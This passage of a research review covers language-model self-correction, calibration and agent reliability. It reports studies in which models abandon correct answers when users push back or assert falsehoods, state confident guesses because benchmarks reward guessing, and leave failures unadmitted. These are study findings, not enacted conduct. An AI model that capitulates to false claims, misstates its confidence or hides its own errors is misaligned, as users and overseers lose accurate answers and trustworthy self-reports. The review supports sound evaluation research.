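Even smaller models did much worse. Aamir (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on their answers to trivia questions. The models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers, respectively, and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. At these rates, challenging a model improves its accuracy only if it was right less than a quarter of the time to begin with. The Qwen model changed its right answers more often in response to "Are you sure?" than to an emotional appeal, and the Llama model did the opposite, so a test that uses only one wording can miss the kind of challenge that most affects a model.

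The scoring method also affects the results. Aamir found that searching the reply for the right answer underestimated, by 18–24 percentage points, how often models gave way. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) warns that the outcome of a comparison can reverse if a model that withdraws its answer without offering another is counted as switching to a different answer.

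Stronger models also change their answers under pressure, especially when the user makes a false claim rather than just expressing doubt. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when given false counter-claims. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 changed a right judgement to a wrong one in 18% of trials.

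### When a second look helps

A tester can also ask for a revision without suggesting that the answer is wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports doing this with 29 open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. In a separate comparison of five ways to ask, all five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, and a neutral request lowered it least.

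One of the largest gains came from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved by 25.5 points on the maths problems even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. It had few right answers to spoil, because only 17.4% of its answers were right at first. That is far below the model's usual score on these problems, so something other than its arithmetic may have gone wrong the first time. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that in models with up to 12 billion weights, most apparent self-correction only repaired the answer's format.

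The test harness can also produce a misleading result. Zhang's run of OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The harness kept the old answer unless the model's output clearly indicated a change. In 869 cases the output explicitly kept the answer, but in another 432 the harness kept it by default.

Intrinsic self-correction works best when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true and false values that satisfy all the conditions. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the conditions. A second pass raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and that of Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed a right answer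 to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the formulas. If the models had just solved each problem again, they would probably have lost more of their right answers, so it seems they could tell which answers were right.

This ability largely disappeared on other tasks. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. These changes nearly cancelled out because it had started with almost twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and its accuracy went from 35% to 34.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points.

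Stav and colleagues also had language models rate how easy it is to check answers to different kinds of reasoning problem. Gains tended to be larger on the kinds rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain less because they have fewer errors left, or because they already correct themselves while reasoning.

### Which step fails?

To find out, Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested detection and repair separately on 500 school maths problems:

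| Model | Right at first | Errors | Errors detected | Errors fixed on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |

Yin Li concludes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which resist correction. This may be true, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat fixed 5 of its 30 errors, and three more fixes would have put it level with GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three models are also old. Each model corrected its own errors, so DeepSeek-Chat faced mainly the problems that were hard even for a strong model. Its lower rate doesn't show that it is worse at self-correction, because the others might have done no better on the same problems.

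The detection figures lack the control described above, because Yin Li showed the models only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Claude 3 Haiku's results are still informative. It fixed almost three times as many errors as it detected, so it probably solved many problems from scratch without noticing the mistakes.

In an earlier paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen and colleagues reported that models were poor at finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning but could correct the solution once told where the step was. In Yin Li's experiment, the models located the errors themselves, and when they were given this location as a hint, the correction rate of the two weaker models fell by about half. DeepSeek-Chat fixed 8 errors with hints and 5 without, although Yin Li writes that hints hurt all three models.

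In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) made errors easier to locate by having models write one self-contained step at a time. When a solution is wrong, the model names the first faulty step. The harness then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. With numbered steps, the eight models cut out the first error in 36–90% of cases, compared with 17–67% when they wrote ordinary continuous reasoning. After a successful cut, they were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer. The study took the consensus of three Claude models as the correct location of each error, so these figures are better for comparing the two formats than as absolute scores.

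In that experiment an answer key told the models which solutions were wrong. When they had to judge this themselves, they flagged about 76% of wrong solutions but also about 25% of right ones. They ended up fixing 10.8% of the wrong answers and spoiling 3.9% of the right ones. At these rates, self-correction improves accuracy only if a model starts with fewer than about 73% of its answers right. A model that starts with 800 right answers out of 1,000 would fix about 22 and spoil about 31. Samanta and colleagues conclude that detecting mistakes is now the bottleneck.

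*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also found that four open models failed mainly at noticing errors while they reasoned. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error had been located, so fixing errors can be a serious obstacle too.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the repair step on its own. Nineteen models were given writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a fixed number of words. After each draft, a program reported everything that was still wrong, for example that the text was three words too long. The models could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0% and Qwen3 1.7B in 17.4%. The best current models can evidently repair this kind of error almost every time if something else finds it. The experiment doesn't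 show whether they would have found it themselves.

Size alone didn't explain which models succeeded. When revising the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B met the requirements in 76–85% of cases, while three somewhat larger models did so in only 8–34%. Most failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word. Removing the earlier drafts and reports from the conversation helped two models stop repeating drafts, but raised their final success rates by only 5 and 11 percentage points. Having its earlier errors in context therefore explains some of a model's difficulty, but far from all of it.

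### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model that leaves an error standing may not know better, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui compared identical errors in users' messages and in models' own answers. Tsui calls the difference the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share right when the error is in the model's answer) / (share right when it is in the user's message)

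If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 20% of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The 64.5% average for 14 models mentioned at the start covers three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 maths problems with errors that other language models had made.

When Tsui appended "Wait" to the faulty answer and let the model continue, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from only 11.7% of the errors without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, about as many as with its reasoning mode on. The model must already have been able to correct most of these errors. But every answer in the test contained an error, so these figures don't show how often adding "Wait" would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one.

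Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary collections of training conversations, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that could introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, so the model probably learned a habit of rechecking rather than new maths. Even with a smaller blind spot, the retrained model still corrected few errors on the hardest problems, recovering from 23% of those in its own answers and 30% of those in users' messages.

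Evidence from inside two models supports this explanation. Tsui recorded their activations at the end of each error and calculated the average difference between when the error was the model's own and when it was a user's. Using this difference to shift the activations for the model's own errors towards those for a user's made both models correct more of their own errors. Shifts of the same size in a random direction mostly had little effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

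The gap is much harder to measure for errors that a model makes by itself, because testers can plant errors, such as "1 + 1 = 3", that the model would rarely make unprompted. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them there. This is a lower bound on how many of the errors the models knew enough to correct, because a model may also fail to use what it knows when the error is in the user's message. For the errors they missed, the test doesn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

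Few results of this kind exist for the newest commercial models, because the test requires writing part of the model's answer for it, which most companies don't allow. Tsui could run it on two older Claude models, 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4, which had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

### When a model writes "Wait" by itself

Reasoning models often write "Wait" unprompted, which looks like self-correction. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million pieces of reasoning, mostly by small models, and used GPT-4o to identify those in which the model changed its approach midway. Only 6.31% contained such a change. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 2.57% of the time after a change and 16.44% of the time otherwise.

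That comparison makes changes of approach look worse than they are. More than four fifths of them occurred on sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed approach. On maths problems, its answers were right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% when it didn't, but this gap partly reflects which problems prompted a change. When the researchers compared answers to the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. On crossword clues there was no clear effect. So a change of approach may mostly be a sign that the model is having difficulty with the problem.

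They also asked the model to reconsider after it had answered. On maths problems, it turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 23.3% of its wrong answers and spoiled 22.8% of its right ones. These rates are so close that they don't suggest the model could tell its errors from its right answers. Accuracy rose because two thirds of the answers were wrong to begin with. At the same rates, a model that started above 51% would have lost accuracy.

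### What a success or a failure shows

If a model corrects an error without outside help, it can do so under that prompt. This doesn't show that it noticed the error, since it may have solved the problem again, as Claude 3 Haiku probably did. It also doesn't show that the model would correct itself unprompted. The model's own explanation of the error is weak evidence as well. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models, found that a model's explanation of an error can fail to match its accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

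Failures are even harder to interpret, because a model may also recognise an error and not report it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle. They changed only the random choices made during training, and rewarded the model for solving the puzzle but not for admitting failure. The 20 versions solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 34% and 49%, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affected only rounding, moved the share of failures admitted between 19% and 85%.

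Such small differences in training seem unlikely to have changed the model's ability to recognise a wrong sum so drastically. A further experiment suggests that they changed its reporting habits instead. In training, the model had learned to begin an admission after a paragraph break. Inserting that break made admissions more frequent and more consistent across versions, whereas adding a message that the answer was wrong made them no more consistent. Feng and colleagues caution that when a model doesn't report an error, we can't tell whether it recognised the error. Retraining a model could therefore change how often it admits failure without changing its accuracy scores.

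If a model fails to correct a mistake, a tester can allow a longer reply, move the error into the user's message, or append "Wait". The tester can also make the same change to right answers as a control. If the model then corrects the errors and leaves most right answers unchanged, it had the knowledge but wasn't using it. If none of these changes works, the model may lack the knowledge, or the tester may not have found the right prompt.

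## Does a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

A model that can't correct a mistake could still warn its user by reporting low confidence in the answer. How useful these warnings are depends on the model's calibration and discrimination, which testers usually measure with three scores.

### Three scores for the same ten answers

Suppose three systems answer the same ten questions, and each gets the same seven right:

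- System A gives every answer a confidence of 70%.
- System B gives 100% to five of its right answers and 40% to its other five answers, two of which are right.
- System C gives 100% to its seven right answers and 90% to its three wrong ones.

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a tester groups answers by confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. With groups ten percentage points wide, all of system C's answers fall into the top group. Their average confidence is 97% and 70% of them are right, so the ECE is 0.27.

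The Brier score works as it does for forecasts. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. System A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

The third score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. For system B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and the other 6 are ties, so its AUROC is (15 + 3) / 21, or about 0.86.

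| System | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.243 | 1 |

System A is like the earlier quiz, where a constant confidence of 0.7 was perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. System C has the worst Brier score, but a user who knew how it reports confidence could reject every answer given with less than 100% confidence.

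The ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers. Suppose a system gives 60% confidence to five answers, all of them right, and 80% to five others, two of them right. In a single group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate group for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.4.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, rely mainly on the Brier score, which needs no groups and rewards honesty. If an answer has a probability q of being right, stating p gives an expected score of

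q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p = q. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a reward for discrimination, plus a × (1 − a), where a is the share of right answers. For system B this gives 0 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.12. The last term is largest when half the answers are right, so a less accurate forecaster can get a better score. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, better than system A, which is right almost three times as often.

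### Four ways to obtain a confidence

All three scores need a confidence for each answer, and testers have four main ways to get one.

Testers need grey-box access to see a model's token probabilities, and companies increasingly withhold it. On a multiple-choice question, the tester can read the probability the model gave each letter. Free-text answers are harder to measure because the probability of one answer is split between different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Written reasoning also makes these probabilities less useful. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found that models in a reasoning mode tended to put nearly all the probability on one letter. They had already settled on an answer by then, so the probability was a poor measure of how hard the question had been.

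A tester can ask a model to state its confidence as a number through any chat window. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. That seems too strong as a general claim, since some models' stated confidence does track their accuracy, but a "90%" is not by itself evidence that the answer is likely to be right.

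Repeating the question and counting the answers takes more time and money but no special access to the model. The method works well when a model makes up a different answer each time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for one researcher's dissertation, all wrong. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake, as it might if it believed Sydney was the capital of Australia.

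Finally, the tester can offer the model a choice with something at stake, such as answering for points or passing. The model doesn't have to give a number for its confidence, but its choice may also reflect its willingness to take risks. A model that never passes may be sure of every answer, or training may have taught it always to answer.

### Calibration before and after preference training

The best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the token probabilities large models gave their answers were close to how often those answers were right.

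Training on ordinary text tends to produce this kind of calibration, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives 80% probability to continuations that turn out right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is −0.6 × ln 0.8 − 0.4 × ln 0.2, or about 0.78. Lowering the 80% to 60% would reduce the penalty to about 0.67, so training pushes the model towards 60%.

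Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgements of which answers are better. GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on part of the MMLU exam rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report. The model may still have information about when it is likely to be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues had found that a single rescaling of the probabilities largely corrected a similar loss of calibration, and Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that the confidence such models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

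A model with calibrated token probabilities can still state falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over all 365 dates, and a date sampled from that distribution will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result for arbitrary facts. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

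### Recent models on hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions mentioned earlier, comes with a calibration test. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that each model gives an answer and a confidence, from which a program calculates a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles the ECE, but squaring the gaps before averaging gives large ones more weight. When the exam first appeared in early 2025, models got less than 10% of the questions right, with calibration errors above 80 percentage points. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's figures for 18 February 2026, including these:

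| Model | Right answers | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

A model that was right 46% of the time and always stated 96% confidence would have a calibration error of 50 points, about the same as Gemini's. In August 2025, the most accurate model was right 25.3% of the time and also had a calibration error of 50 points. Over the next six months, the top accuracy nearly doubled, but the leading model's calibration error stayed about the same.

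These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident models are on ordinary questions. Scale AI accepted a question for human review only if several leading models failed it (or did no better than chance, if it was multiple-choice). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 20 wrong. On an exam made only of those 20 questions, its confidence would be 80% and its accuracy zero. Later models were not used to select the questions, but they may well share some of their predecessors' misconceptions. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, which would make some correct, confident answers look overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that the official answers to about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

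*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) gives a more favourable picture of the strongest models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model supposedly can't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They put each question to 15 models three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

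A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, but much of the score reflects accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7% confidence. Varying its confidence reduced that by 28%. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%, so varying confidence cut the volunteer's score by half. The volunteer seems to have had a better sense of which answers were wrong, though one person is too few to say anything about people in general.

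The strongest models were underconfident on the supposedly unknowable questions. They gave their answers a 25% chance of being correct but were right much more often, so the questions or the answer options must have contained clues to the correct answers.

Published calibration results lag behind the newest models. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 53.2% for the autumn 2026 model Gemini 4 Argon on HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the exam. Accuracy alone doesn't show how confident the model was in its wrong answers.

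### Why guessing pays

Models may give confident wrong answers partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, found that the great majority of popular benchmarks grade this way.

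On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer choosing between them by accuracy alone would therefore have picked o4-mini, the less trustworthy model.

Kalai and colleagues recommend subtracting a penalty L for each wrong answer and stating L in the question. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × L. Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better when

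p > L / (1 + L)

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

One experiment tested how grading changes which model looks best, using a simple way of reducing errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With no mention of a penalty, this cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. The change looks harmful if only accuracy counts, but it raises Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 if each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

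Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer also reveals overconfidence, without asking it for a numerical confidence estimate. When a wrong answer lost 3 points and the models did not use the double check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. They should have answered only when more than 75% sure, but fewer than 75% of their answers were right.

The argument shows what accuracy-based tests reward, but not how much of today's overconfidence comes from those rewards. Real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that abstains well under explicit rules may still guess in ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

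### Answer it yourself or hand it over

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer each question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The design comes from research on animals, which can't state their confidence but can skip a trial when unsure. Ackerman first tested the model alone on the same questions to find out which ones it got right. The game then starts with a record of 50 other questions that shows how reliable the teammate is.

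The team would score higher if the model could tell which questions it knows and passed the rest to its teammate. Suppose each of them gets 60% of the questions right. If the model answers only the 60% it knows, and the teammate gets 60% of the rest right, the team scores 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 84%. If the model can't tell which questions it knows, the team stays at 60%.

A model could play well without any sense of its own confidence by passing on questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after accounting for others. The controls were topic, answer type, length, the share of non-letter characters and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

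In tests of 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, on four sets of questions, the partial correlation between knowing the answer and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, though newer models generally did better. Part of the problem was that the confidence signal was weak. Where token probabilities were available, their AUROC was only between 0.5 and 0.75. Ackerman also tested whether models passed on questions where their answer probabilities had been most spread out, and the partial correlation for this reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

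A question's visible difficulty often predicted the choice at least as well as these signals did, and models misjudged that difficulty. Several handed over more of the questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. Other habits also made the choices worse, and OpenAI's models were especially unlikely to hand over a question. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above that of the better player, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

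The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. A model that can work out what it would have said can avoid repeating it. Answers also vary for other reasons, so a control prompt says only that the earlier response "was lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers after the control prompt and 60% after being told it was wrong, the rate has risen by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

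Ackerman also checked whether models were changing their answers by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making their choices noisier. A random chooser, for example, would not do better than chance on questions it had first got wrong, and a model that picked implausible options would not favour its original second choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of the three strategies could explain.

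Ackerman concludes that these models have a limited ability to detect and use an internal confidence signal. The controls make this more plausible than stated confidence alone would, but they cover only the cues Ackerman thought to include. As Ackerman notes, a model might also have learned in training which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. It could then choose well without detecting anything about the particular question.

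### Five tests that disagree

Confidence can also be informative on one set of questions and useless on another. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, gave eight models a battery of five behavioural tests (despite the name, it doesn't use activations):

- answering 24 questions with a confidence from 1 to 10
- finding errors in 20 arguments and claims
- judging whether each of 10 questions is answerable
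- answering 12 factual questions with a confidence from 0 to 100
- finding mistakes in 12 chains of reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of the eight models on the first test (88 out of 100) and the worst on the fourth (41). On the fourth test, it gave eleven of its twelve answers a confidence of 100 and the other a confidence of 95. The scoring program marked four answers wrong, and the model had given each of them a confidence of 100. A company that sent only answers with a confidence below 80 to a human reviewer would have caught none of these four.

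The 47-point gap is harder to interpret than it looks because the two tests use different formulas. The first test scores the correlation between confidence and correctness, so system C in the earlier example would get full marks despite its overconfidence. The fourth test uses a Brier score with deductions for confidence that hardly varies. Without the deductions, Flash would have scored 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still 88. One of Flash's four "errors" was a correct list of the 1998 physics laureates, which the program rejected because it included a middle initial. Still, regardless of the formula, Flash's confidence was almost the same on all twelve questions.

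Oliveira calls the battery exploratory and says it is not a validated scale of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. In the answers of 69 human participants, none of the five tests met both of the reliability standards set in advance. Oliveira had predicted a correlation of at least +0.30 between education and score, but it was −0.07. Across only eight models, the overall scores had no clear relationship with other benchmarks. Oliveira also set the thresholds for the deductions after seeing the data. The result for Flash doesn't depend on whether the battery measures metacognition, but a model's total score is hard to interpret.

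### Calibrated on average

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it can't be checked on a single one. If a model assigns 70% confidence to an answer that turns out to be wrong, the 70% may still have been reasonable. Even a model that is well calibrated across a whole set of questions can be poorly calibrated on parts of it.

Suppose a medical assistant states 80% confidence in every answer. It gets 95 of 100 questions about common diseases right and 65 of 100 about rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated on the full set, but its answers about rare diseases are 15 percentage points less reliable than stated. If a specialist clinic then asks 20 questions about common diseases and 180 about rare ones, accuracy will fall to about 68% and the expected calibration error (ECE) will rise from 0 to about 0.12, although the assistant hasn't changed. Testers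 can look for such differences by scoring each kind of question separately, if they identify the relevant kinds and have enough questions of each.

A developer can also make a system calibrated without giving the model any sense of doubt. If a model attaches 95% confidence to every answer but only 70% of its answers are right, a harness can replace each "95%" with "70%" without changing the model. The system is then perfectly calibrated on similar questions.

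Training the model itself can change more than the confidence it states, but perhaps not much more. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Strongly overconfident errors nearly disappeared on one set of questions. The experimenters concluded from the model's activations that training had mainly changed how the model turned a signal it already had into a stated number. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models can contain good information about whether they are right, even when their stated confidence hardly reflects it. A model may therefore have such information even if its stated confidence is badly calibrated, and good calibration doesn't show that the model uses it.

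Discrimination is harder to add from outside. Rescaling the confidence levels without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on how often right answers rank above wrong ones. To raise it, a harness needs information about which questions the model is more likely to get wrong. A list of topics on which the model usually fails would be enough, so even a high AUROC could come from knowledge about kinds of questions rather than doubt about a particular answer.

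## Do these properties hold when a model acts over many steps?

The results so far mostly concern single answers, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its probability of getting t steps in a row right is p^t, so with p = 99% it completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. It has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 69 steps at p = 99% and 693 at p = 99.9%. A small difference on a test of single answers can therefore mean a tenfold difference in how many steps an agent can complete half the time.

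Both assumptions are doubtful. An agent that repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. An agent may do worse if one mistake leads to others, which is plausible because it reads its own earlier output and its actions change the environment it works in. For example, if it cancels the wrong booking, every later step starts from that error.

### How earlier errors lead to new ones

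Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a very simple task. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing out its reasoning. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

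The researchers also scored each addition separately, so that a wrong total at one turn didn't count against the next. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. To test whether the length of the conversation or the errors in it caused the drop, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a set that had a chosen error rate. When all the earlier answers were right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too.

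Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most probable way, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error. Because of the blind spot described earlier, a model may also fail to correct its own error, which may then make further errors more likely.

Reasoning removed the effect in this task. With it switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns also helped, while asking them to check their answers helped only partly. A harness can therefore change how errors accumulate without changing the model, although deleting earlier turns is a problem for the many agents that need a record of what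 they have already done.

The adding task has only one right action at each turn, unlike most real work. But Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning also causes failures on more realistic agent benchmarks, such as simulated online shopping. Asking each question in a fresh session is good practice when checking for coherence, but a tester who always does so will miss this effect.

### Twelve measures of reliability

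Rabanser and colleagues, whose results on calibration came up at the start, measured four aspects of an agent's reliability in twelve ways:

| Aspect | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
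| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The 15 models made five attempts at each task in the airline simulation and in GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Where possible, the researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers, so agents in ordinary use may be even less consistent.

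If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This is 0 for p = 0.5, 0.36 for p = 0.8 and 1 for p = 1. It is also 1 for p = 0, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The final score is the average over all tasks.

Two agents that are both right 60% of the time can get very different scores. One that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, and its users can learn which tasks to give it. One with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04. It will solve a given task at least once in five runs 99% of the time, but will solve it in all five only 8% of the time. With only five runs, chance alone makes some tasks look consistent, so an agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2.

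Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order.

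Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data. Several did much worse when the instructions kept the same meaning but contained typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Performance fell more on GAIA than in the airline simulation, possibly because an agent that misreads a GAIA question can run an entirely different web search, whereas the simulation allows few valid actions.

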